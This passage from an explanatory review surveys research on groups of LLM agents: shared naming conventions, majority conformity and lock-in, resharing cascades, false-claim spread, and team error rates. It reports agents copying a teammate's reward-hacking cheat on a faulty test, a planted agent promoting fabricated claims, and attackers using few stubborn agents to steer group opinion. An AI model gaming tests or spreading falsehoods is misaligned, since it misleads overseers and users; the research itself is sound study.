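If an agent whose record contains only one word is certain to name it again, every rate is zero in two states of the group. In each state, all the records contain only the same word. To find out whether such an agreement would last, Flint and colleagues calculated what happens if a few agents have slightly different records. The agreement is stable if the share of these agents shrinks, and the group moves away from it if their share grows.

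In most cases, agreement on the preferred word is stable, and agreement on the other word may be too. If both are stable, the starting point determines which word the group settles on, and a group that begins with empty records starts on the preferred word's side of the tipping point. For Llama's *less* and *more*, neither agreement is stable, so large groups keep using a mixture of both words.

The equation leaves out chance, so it describes a real group only when chance averages out. If each agent's first pick is a fair coin toss, the share that picks the first word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points in a group of ten, 1.6 points in a group of a thousand and half a point in a group of ten thousand. In a small group, a chance imbalance at the start can fill most of the records with one word before the agents' unequal responses have much effect. In a large group, that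 early imbalance is tiny, and the unequal responses push all the agents in the same direction.

This would also account for the wide range of critical sizes, since the weaker the push, the larger the group it needs to outweigh chance, from a pair of agents to thousands. It also fits Llama's reversal. The smallest groups agree so quickly that the agents' first picks, which favour *straight*, decide the outcome. In larger groups, the agents' responses to their records favour *gay* and have time to outweigh the first picks.

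### How far the result reaches

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models in the first experiment only reproduce conventions they encountered in training, where descriptions of the naming game are presumably common. Ashery and colleagues had already run Llama 3 with random six-character strings and with reworded prompts, and groups of its agents still showed biases. Their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) adds that a model may recognise a game and still take its prompt literally, and that agents cannot reach agreement without adapting to the choices they encounter.

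The later work on group size is a better answer. A prompt that never mentions a group cannot reveal its size, and the simulated agents draw from the same table at every size. If Llama's choice of *gay* were a memorised answer, it would not depend on whether the group had five members or six. Training certainly shaped how the models respond to each record, so Barrie and Törnberg may be right about where the agents' habits come from. But the same habits produce different winning words at different group sizes, so habits alone don't determine which word wins.

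Agreement alone is weak evidence that agents influenced one another. In the *Benchmarking* study, six models agreed on a name as early as the study's test could detect agreement. Full records of the game exist for five of them, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions. Those agents were responding to a common signal, the order of the list, and did not need to influence one another. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list.

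Testing a single agent can reveal these group outcomes, although Quadir writes that no amount of such testing would. Flint and colleagues worked them out from a single model's answers to 1,365 different records. Asking the model once for its preference is not enough. Their method needs few enough queries that an operator could use it before launching a large group, but only when the choice is very simple. With ten words instead of two, a turn has 100 possible outcomes and a five-turn memory has about ten billion possible records. For agents that converse freely, nobody could test every possible record.

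The word "misalignment" in the title of Flint and colleagues' paper may suggest more than they found. The bias they describe is a gap, within the game, between what agents pick alone and what their group settles on, and they do not present it as a departure from human values. The words refer to nobody in the game, so a group that agrees on *gay* has expressed no view about gay people. Either word earns the same points, and the researchers could have set the outcome at any time by naming a word in the prompt. The finding matters more for groups whose operators haven't noticed that their agents are settling anything, such as which supplier to try first or how to label a type of customer, but nobody has yet shown that the same distortions appear there. Flint and colleagues did test a version in which agents add short reasons for their choices. Larger groups again developed stronger preferences,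 but it remains open whether reversals occur.

The models in both studies are now old. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, played a related game with newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. Their agents choose between meaningless labels and remember only what they hear, and the prompt doesn't mention points. Groups of only Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still settled on one label, but which label won varied by chance. This suggests that a collective bias is not inevitable, although the contrast with the earlier results could be due to either the different rules or the newer model.

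Minegishi and colleagues then mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in equal numbers and gave each model its own starting label. In all seven families they tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. When they paired only two models, the larger one's label won 81% of the time for Claude and 67% for GPT-5, against 50% by chance. They attribute this to larger models repeating the most common label in their memory more consistently, so that other agents' labels influence them less. If that holds in practice, an operator who adds a few strong agents to a group of cheaper ones may also change what the group agrees on.

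## Groups of agents that follow the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about its group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested a more direct kind of influence. They showed each agent the opinions of the whole group, often on contested political subjects, and asked which opinion it supported. They were testing whether conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority opinion, can keep a group on an opinion that its members lean against.

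### What each agent sees

Each group has 50 agents, all copies of one model, and each agent starts with one of two opinions. A program picks an agent at random and shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' short random names and current opinions. The prompt asks the agent to reply with only the opinion it wants to support. It contains no arguments, no record of earlier rounds and no reason to agree, and it doesn't mention the agent's own current opinion. The answer becomes that agent's new opinion, and the program picks another agent.

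De Marzo and colleagues used nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and small commercial models from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 families. They turned reasoning off or down to the minimum, so the models answered almost immediately. The 100 pairs of opinions were mostly political, such as gun control against gun rights, but six were everyday ones, such as tea against coffee.

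One pair was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". From an even split, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups stayed with it and others moved away. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" from "fossil fuels", no matter how many agents started on fossil fuels, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to self-identification.

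De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. This definition doesn't depend on which opinion is better, so a group that would choose tea from an even split but stays on coffee is also misaligned.

### The pull of the majority and the agent's own bias

To explain the difference between pairs, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the list it sees. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 when everybody supports A. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent picks A is close to

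*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so *P* runs from 0 to 1. The number *β* is the majority force. At *β* = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and at a very high *β* it nearly always joins the majority. The number *h* is the agent's own bias, which is positive if it leans towards A. Because *h* is added to *m*, a bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as a 60–40 majority.

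De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already found this curve, without the bias, for arbitrary opinions in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). The Curie-Weiss model of a magnet gives the same curve. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the others, while heat disturbs it. According to *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009), Pierre Weiss proposed the model in 1907 to explain Pierre Curie's measurements of how metals such as iron lose their magnetism as they get hotter. Mark Kac later studied a version, described in *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013), in which every atom interacts with every other, just as every agent here sees the whole group. A stronger majority force corresponds to a lower temperature, and the bias corresponds to an outside magnet that favours one direction.

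A large group settles when the opinions its agents are about to choose match the ones they already hold, which gives the condition *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

### When a disfavoured opinion lasts

Physicists often write the condition as *m* = tanh(*βm* + *h*), where *h* already includes the factor *β*. The example below uses this form, so its values of *h* are *β* times those of De Marzo and colleagues.

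Suppose that *β* = 1.5 and that the agents lean towards A. The table shows what the condition predicts for a large group.

| Bias *h* | Chance of picking A from an even split | Starting share on B needed to stay there | Share on B if the whole group starts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | over 50% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 55% | over 60% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | over 75% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 65% | no share is enough | 3% |

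With a bias of 0.1 towards A, the size of the starting majority decides the outcome. If 55% of the group starts on B, the agents' bias outweighs that majority and the group moves to A. If 65% does, each agent sees enough support for B to outweigh its bias, and its own choice adds to the majority that the next agent sees. The group then settles with 90% on B, even though every member would choose A slightly more often than not if the list were evenly split.

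The limit is a bias of about 0.21, or 0.14 in the notation of De Marzo and colleagues. They derive it from the point where the settled state on B is about to disappear, which gives

|*h*| = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*).

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 1.5 the formula gives 0.577 − 0.439 = 0.138, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.21. Beyond the limit the group returns to A from any start, though it may do so slowly. With a bias of 0.3 and every agent updating at once, B's share falls from 100% to 92, 87, 83, 80, 77, 74, 70, 64, 56 and 44% in successive rounds before it collapses, so someone who checked after five rounds might think the group was stuck.

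A stronger majority force raises the limit sharply. At *β* = 3 the limit is about 1.30, which means a group can stay on B even when each agent would pick A from an even split 93% of the time. Below *β* = 1, the pull toward the majority is too weak to lock the group into either option.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. A group can stay on the disfavoured opinion for these pairs, but how often this happens depends on the group's starting opinions, and the researchers give no overall rate. To check the limit, they ran ten groups on each of 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured opinion. Groups within the predicted limit tended to stay on that opinion, and groups beyond it switched to the favoured one.

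In these experiments, the researchers set the starting majority themselves. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, instead attributes the disfavoured outcomes to early interactions that created a false majority, which could happen in real groups. A group with a clear bias that starts evenly split will normally settle on the opinion it favours.

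### Why removing the cause does not undo it

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, their name for committed agents like those in the naming game, and later removed them. With a pair of opinions within the limit, 35 stubborn agents backing biological sex classification moved a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents to that opinion, and the group kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. The choice between renewable and non-renewable energy is beyond the limit, and although 225 stubborn agents moved the ordinary ones there too, the ordinary agents went back as soon as the stubborn agents were removed.

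The agents don't remember the stubborn ones, and the group's past affects them only through the current list of opinions. Once a large enough majority on that list favours B, the agents keep giving answers that favour B. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It also explains why a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

In the earlier example, with *β* = 1.5, a bias of 0.1 and 50 ordinary agents, De Marzo and colleagues' equation implies that eight stubborn agents backing B are enough to move the group from A to B. If all eight are then removed, the group stays at about 90% on B, and moving it back takes three stubborn agents backing A. An operator who finds and removes the intruders would therefore also have to reset the agents' opinions or push the group towards A. In a real group of 50, chance would make these numbers less exact, and it could in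 principle return the group to A without intervention after a long wait.

De Marzo and colleagues found that for some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the ordinary ones were enough. An attacker may need fewer, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees. A few accounts can look like a majority if they post far more than the rest or if a ranking algorithm promotes them.

The lock-in also occurs with other prompts. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports hysteresis in Qwen and Mistral models with factual claims. Implausible claims were harder to establish, but once the group believed them, the consensus held just as firmly. The gap between the conditions needed to form a consensus and those needed to break it was therefore widest for the least plausible claim, while a plausible claim showed no gap.

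### Larger groups and stronger models

The main results are for groups of 50. De Marzo and colleagues also measured the response curve of three models on three pairs with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink, perhaps because a long list of other agents outweighs it. They conclude that larger groups are at least as susceptible, and possibly more so for pairs near the limit. They didn't run the full simulations for the larger groups, but this follows if the curve holds.

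This contradicts earlier work by De Marzo and colleagues. In 2024, they found that the majority force weakened as groups grew, until the agents could no longer reach agreement. They estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups too large to agree would also be unable to lock in a bad agreement.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. GPT-4o followed a 75–25 majority perfectly at every group size and erred only on narrow majorities in long lists. When Itkin put the tally in the prompt, the decline with group size disappeared. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in a long list when asked only that, so the weakness seems to arise when the model has to choose without counting first. The reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline, so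 the limit on group size may be a defect of older models. Its exact value is also uncertain, since Itkin puts GPT-4o's at around 900.

De Marzo and colleagues expect lock-in to get worse as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. In their comparison of larger and smaller models from the same family, the effect was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found the opposite trend. Their agents each picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups also saw a running count of earlier recommendations. Across 13 models, seeing the counts changed recommendations less for more capable models, and two to three times as much for models that didn't reason as for those that did.

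The difference probably comes from the information the agent has. A capable model can judge lyrics for itself, but a pair of labels and a list of names give it almost nothing to go on except the majority. In that case, a model that reads its input more accurately will follow the majority more reliably.

Hashemi and colleagues also show how a group can produce its own early majority when all counts start at zero. For every model, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later success better than the songs' independent appeal did. In the human experiment they based theirs on, popularity drifted back towards independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. Under the same popularity ranking, the drift in the LLM groups varied in direction and averaged about zero. The comparison is loose because people, unlike the agents, listened to the music and chose how many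 songs to try.

### What the design leaves out

De Marzo and colleagues write that individually aligned agents can become collectively misaligned, but they never use an agent's answer in isolation as the baseline. Their *h* comes from answers that agents gave while seeing a list of other agents. Given the collective bias seen in the naming game, these two baselines may differ. Hashemi and colleagues avoided this problem by having 1,440 agents per model choose without any information about the others.

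The bias may also combine several effects. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separates a model's lean on the topic from its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt. The S-shaped curve appeared with all of them, but the fitted numbers changed enough that a pair could lock in under one wording and not under another.

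All 50 agents are copies of one model, so they share the same bias and none is harder to persuade than the others. For mixed groups, Minegishi and colleagues had to give each AI model its own strength of pull in a similar physical model. Three models of nearly equal size from different families won 39, 36 and 25% of the runs, so no model clearly dominated. The random names also give the agents no information about who is speaking. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. Asking the models to reason first cut the unlabelled figure to 6.7%, which suggests that agents that reason before answering will conform less.

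The agents have no tools, task or stakes, and most of the questions have no agreed answer. Models still conform when there is a right answer. Dolan reports that in Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly alone began to give wrong answers once a group did, and that the effect was stronger when the prompt called the others scientists or judges than when it called them children. Discussing the earlier study with arbitrary options, De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards would probably make agreement easier.

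On real tasks, one example may be enough to spread a behavior through a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. After a single teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, most agents of several models copied it, and across the team experiment 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated too. The rule against cheating had little effect on most models once they saw that a cheat had worked. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The majority curve cannot describe either response.

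## Posts that spread through a network of agents

In the naming game and the majority experiments, agents met partners from the whole group or saw everyone's opinion at once. On a social network, an account sees only what the accounts it follows have done, so the pattern of links also affects what spreads. Baumann and Starnini studied this with agents that decide whether to reshare a political post. An information cascade occurs when a few agents share the post, then some of their contacts do, and so on.

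Economists use the term "cascade" more strictly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, reserve it for cases where a person does best to ignore their own information. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is more likely right than wrong, and sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt even against her own hint, because Ann's hint was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was. Everyone after Carol is in the same position, so later decisions reveal nothing about the hints of the people making them. Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time and anyone with balanced evidence tosses a coin. About a quarter of such chains then end with everybody making the wrong choice. If a large group pooled its hints instead,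 they would almost certainly reveal the right one.

Baumann and Starnini's agents have no private hints, and there is no correct answer about whether to share a post. Baumann and Starnini use "cascade" as Watts (2002) does in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, to mean any herd-like spread in which people act on what others do.

### A thousand agents and four posts

Each simulation has 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers linked them in three kinds of network. Two kinds link agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in the sparse one and five in the denser one. The third is a hub network, where agents have almost six contacts on average. In the hub network, 71% of agents have only three to five contacts, while the best-connected agent in any of the generated networks had 155.

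A program picks some agents at random as seeds, which share the post from the start. In each round, it asks every agent whose contacts have newly shared the post whether to share it too. An agent that declines is asked again when another contact shares the post, but an agent that has shared it never withdraws it. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

The model plays a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The prompt contains the post, the number of followed accounts that support it and the total number followed, and the model must answer YES or NO. The prompt includes no arguments, names or earlier decisions.

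The four posts read "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". The answers reflect how one model completes one prompt, so they are not a guide to the merits of the posts or to how people would react to them.

### How a single agent responds

The response function *f*(*m*, *k*) is the chance that an agent shares a post in a single decision when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini measured this function with 200 prompts for each combination of *m* and *k*, for *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

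An agent's chance of sharing a post depends on both the number of its contacts who have shared it, *m*, and the fraction *m*/*k* of its *k* contacts that they make up. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share has at most a 1% chance of sharing, while one that sees 20 of 100 has a chance between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts become more likely than not to share once six or seven have done so, whereas agents with 152 contacts need roughly 12 to 18. Better-connected agents therefore need more of their contacts to share, but a smaller fraction of them. Evidence on people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype in which users' thresholds, measured as fractions, did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had.

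The content of the post matters most when an agent has few contacts:

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has shared | When 1 of 3 has shared |
|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 41% | 20% |
| Migration must be stopped | 4% | 2% |
| The police should be defunded | 69% | 23% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 100% | 82% |

Because agents get repeated chances, a low chance per decision can add up. An agent that ends with *m* sharing contacts has had up to *m* opportunities, so the chance that it has shared by then is

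*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

With a 20% chance at each of three exposures, for example, an agent ends up sharing 49% of the time.

### When a small seed reaches most of the network

In Watts's model, each agent adopts a behaviour once a fixed fraction of its contacts, its threshold, has done so. If there are few initial adopters and the network is sparse, hardly any agent starts with two contacts that have adopted the behaviour. It can then spread only through agents that switch after just one contact does, which Watts calls vulnerable. An agent with a threshold of 25% is vulnerable if it has four contacts or fewer. A few initial adopters can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that extends across the whole network.

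For agents that respond with some probability instead of a fixed threshold, Watts' cascade condition becomes

Σₖ *w*ₖ (*k* − 1) *F*(1, *k*) > 1.

Here *w*ₖ is the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. Such a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent, since an agent with four contacts is at the end of twice as many links as an agent with two. The factor is *k* − 1 because the post arrived through one of the agent's *k* links. The left side is a branching number that counts only agents switched on by a single sharer.

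On the sparse network, a link leads to an agent with two contacts 27% of the time and to one with three contacts equally often. For the gun post, agents with two contacts contribute 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27, and those with three contribute 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44. Agents with a single contact contribute nothing because they have nobody else to pass the post to. Those with four or more add only 0.08 because they mostly ignore a lone sharer. The total is 0.79, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts.

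Even the gun post therefore falls short of the condition, but the condition applies only to a vanishingly small seed. Baumann and Starnini calculate that a seed of about 1.6% of the agents grows to about 73%. At a branching number of 0.79, each agent that a seed prompts to share starts a chain of about 1/(1 − 0.79), or 4.8, sharers, including itself. With 16 seeds in a network of 1,000, these chains produce enough sharers that some agents see two at once, and agents that ignored one sharer begin to share.

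The 73% is also close to the maximum possible in this network, because some agents have no contacts and others belong to small clusters with no link to the rest. Watts gives the share *S* of agents in the one large connected part as the solution of *S* = 1 − e^(−*zS*), where *z* is the average number of contacts. For *z* = 2, *S* is about 80%.

The 1.6% and 73% figures are theoretical predictions based on the measured response. The runs with the live model started at seeds of 2%, and the gun post reached half of the agents from a seed of about 3%. In a network of only 1,000 agents, chance smooths out the sudden jump that the theory predicts.

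The next table gives the seed that the theory requires for each post to reach half of the agents.

| Post | Sparse network | Denser random network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

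Three posts spread more easily when agents have more contacts, but the gun post needs a larger seed. In Watts's model, extra links give a post more routes but also make each agent harder to switch, because one sharer is a smaller part of what the agent sees. When agents have almost too many contacts for cascades to happen, the group looks stable, but a large cascade is still possible. In one set of 1,000 trials that Watts ran near this limit, only one produced a large cascade, and it took over practically the whole network. Someone who had stopped after a few hundred trials would very likely have called the network safe.

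Watts also found that networks tend to resist random seeds better when some agents have many more contacts than others. But Baumann and Starnini's hub network was easier to tip than the denser random one for all four posts. The results probably differ because Watts gave every agent the same fractional threshold, while LLM agents with many contacts respond to a smaller fraction of them. Presumably, even fewer seeds would be needed if they were placed at the hubs. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues could overturn an established word on their most uneven network with a median of 3% committed agents at the hubs, compared with 16% placed at random and 35% among the least connected agents.

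### Predicting the group from one agent

Baumann and Starnini turned the measured response into a prediction in two ways. They reran the simulation with a random draw from *f*(*m*, *k*) in place of every query to the model. They also used a mean-field calculation that needs no simulation. It follows one number, *q*, the chance that a link leads to an agent that has shared:

*q* = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*(*k*, *q*).

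Here *ρ* is the seed fraction, and *A*(*k*, *q*) is the chance that an agent with *k* contacts shares when each of its other *k* − 1 contacts has shared with probability *q*. Iterating the equation from *q* = 0 raises *q* until both sides are equal, which is where the cascade stops.

Suppose that every agent has five contacts, and that its chance of having shared a post is 10% by the time one contact has, 60% by the time two have and 100% by the time three have. An agent that picks up the post from one contact has four others, so the branching number is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and a post that starts with a single agent soon dies out. If 4% of the agents share the post at the start, it stops spreading once about 12% have shared it. If 6% do, it spreads to everybody. The tipping point is just under 5%, although each agent follows the same rule on either side of it.

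The predictions closely matched the live populations on all three networks, including the seed at which each cascade tipped, though two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Some agreement was certain in advance, because an agent's decision depends only on the post, *m* and *k*, and Baumann and Starnini had measured the response to exactly those. The more useful finding is how wrong the predictions become when the measurements are coarser.

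For one comparison, they averaged the response over every number of contacts found in a network, so that only the fraction of sharers counted. On the hub network, agents with ten or more contacts are 11% of the population but make up 94% of this average, because each number of contacts counts once however many agents have it. The average agent therefore behaves like a hub, and the calculation predicts that every post takes off from a seed of 1% or less, but the posts actually need 4 to 13%. On the sparse network, the average underestimates sharing of the gun post. It gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing instead of 82%, and the calculation does not predict the large cascade.

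Giving every agent the response measured in one large group is usually worse. If that response is taken to depend on the fraction of contacts who have shared a post, every post sweeps every network from a seed of 0.5%, because one sharer among three contacts counts the same as fifty among 150. If it is taken to depend on the number of sharers, almost every cascade stops at its seeds, because the large-group response requires a dozen or more sharers and an agent with three contacts can never see that many. One response per model was enough in the work on shared words and majorities because all agents there faced the same situation. Averaging does no harm on a network where every agent has the same number of contacts, and the error grows as the numbers become more unequal.

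No simple correction removes the error. Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts, or by how often a cascade reaches them, lowers the typical error but leaves some in every case. To remove it, operators would have to measure the full response, and the number of queries this takes grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Real networks also change during the measurement.

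### One small model and one prompt

Baumann and Starnini tested only one small model. The instruction to maximise engagement probably matters a great deal, because it gives the model a reason to share whatever is already popular, and the prompt describes everyone who shared the post as supporting it. An agent told to share only what its owner would endorse might respond to its contacts far less. They also did not test whether the gun post would still differ from the others if reworded. A platform could also change how agents respond by showing the number of sharers, the fraction or neither.

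The agents have no memory. If they remembered declining a post, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the formula for repeated chances would fail. The agents also all run the same model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that how far an agent shifts depends more on its own model's susceptibility than on the other model's influence. A forecast for a mixed group would therefore need a separate response for each model.

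The calculation also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other, but in most groups of friends or colleagues they often are. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* tested this with 30 agents that decided whether to believe a weather forecast. When agents' contacts tended to be linked to each other, the claim reached 67% of the group on average, against 43% on a more random network with equally many links. These links help a claim spread because an agent soon hears it from several contacts. When a claim was moderately plausible, repeated runs under the same conditions ended with either most agents believing it or few, so a prediction based on the average would have matched neither outcome.

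### Claims that agents publish and then find

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six agents private memories and a shared, simulated web. Only one agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim about something that doesn't exist. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched the web, read messages from their contacts, stated whether they accepted the claim and updated their memories. Any agent that accepted it also published a supporting article, which others could find in the next round.

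Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 540 invented claims. When asked about the claims with no other information, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance among the five honest agents ranged from 33.7 to 96.0%, depending on the model and the network. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, Claude Opus 5 40%, GPT-5.5 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85% for the 8-billion-parameter version to 94.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

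The gap between asking a model alone and asking agents in a group overstates how much of this is contagion. A model with no evidence for an invented product has good reason to doubt it, while agents in the group find articles that support it and none that contradict it. A single agent with a search engine might believe the same articles. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents could not publish, so it did not require them to repeat the claim in their own articles.

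More worryingly, removing the fabricator hardly changed acceptance. In tests with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed it after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had moved by less than one percentage point. They compare this with a Chinese case from 2026, in which paid services filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband and several AI assistants then recommended it.

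Reminding agents from the start to think independently cut acceptance of the fabricated claim only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Publishing articles that refuted the claim after the fabricator had left lowered acceptance to 57.1%. Sending a correction directly to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8%, but this requires someone who knows the claim is false and can reach the whole group.

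## Errors in teams of agents with and without a coordinator

Yu and colleagues had to plant a fabricator to start a false claim, but agents doing ordinary work make mistakes on their own. Whether those mistakes reach the team's final answer depends on who, if anyone, checks the work first. Kim and colleagues compared four arrangements that differ in who does this checking. Nobody checks the work of independent agents, peers check each other's work, and a coordinator checks the work of coordinated and hybrid teams.

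### Where teams gained and lost

Every team had three workers, plus a coordinator where the arrangement called for one. Kim and colleagues gave the teams the same prompts and tools as a single agent. They also gave both the same total limit on the text the models could produce, an average of 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Without that limit, a team can look better only because it produces more text. *s³* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, cautions that the apparent gains of large groups can shrink or disappear once budgets match.

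In a January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues gave the often-quoted figure of 180 configurations, which covers nine models, five arrangements (including the single agent) and four sets of tasks. The current version adds two sets of tasks, one of software repairs and one of command-line work, for a total of 260 configurations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind today's models.

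The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
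| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams did about as well as a single agent (−0.3%). The differences on software repairs could easily be noise, since each configuration attempted only 20 repairs.

Financial analysis suits a team because it splits into parts that don't depend on each other. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. In the planning tasks, an agent has to craft an object in the game Minecraft by following steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. The hybrid team's performance fell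 the least on these tasks, by 39%.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, attributes the loss to the extra work of handing tasks over. Suppose a bug fix takes three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent uses 300 tokens. Three specialists also need two handovers. If each handover takes 25 tokens to write, and the next agent uses 20 more to reconstruct what the summary left out, the total is 390. The specialists are worth the extra 90 tokens only if one of them knows or can do something the others can't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a similar loss in practice. The best coding agents its researchers tested lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job.

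Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical tests they cite support a weaker claim, that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The test of whether extra agents help less on those tasks gives a p-value of 0.105 after correcting for there being only six sets of tasks, so the effect could plausibly be due to chance. The rule did hold in 15 of 16 new combinations of model and task. Their formula for choosing the best arrangement picks correctly 87% of the time on configurations like those it was fitted to, but it wrongly chose the hybrid team for all three newer models tested on web research.

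### What the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The most quoted result from Kim and colleagues' study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones only 4.4 times. The study defines two amplification factors, and these figures are for the less obvious one.

The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and is about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor is an estimate, from each run's logs, of how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for coordinated teams.

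Single agents failed 53% of the time and independent teams 63%, which is 1.2 times as often. Coordinated and peer-to-peer teams failed about as often as single agents. The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

The factor is puzzling even as a measure of extra work. It is highest for teams of independent agents, although these agents exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures among them. It also did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658) once the analysis included the other measurements, such as how many turns a team needed. The order of the four factors may be meaningful, but their size is of little use to an operator.

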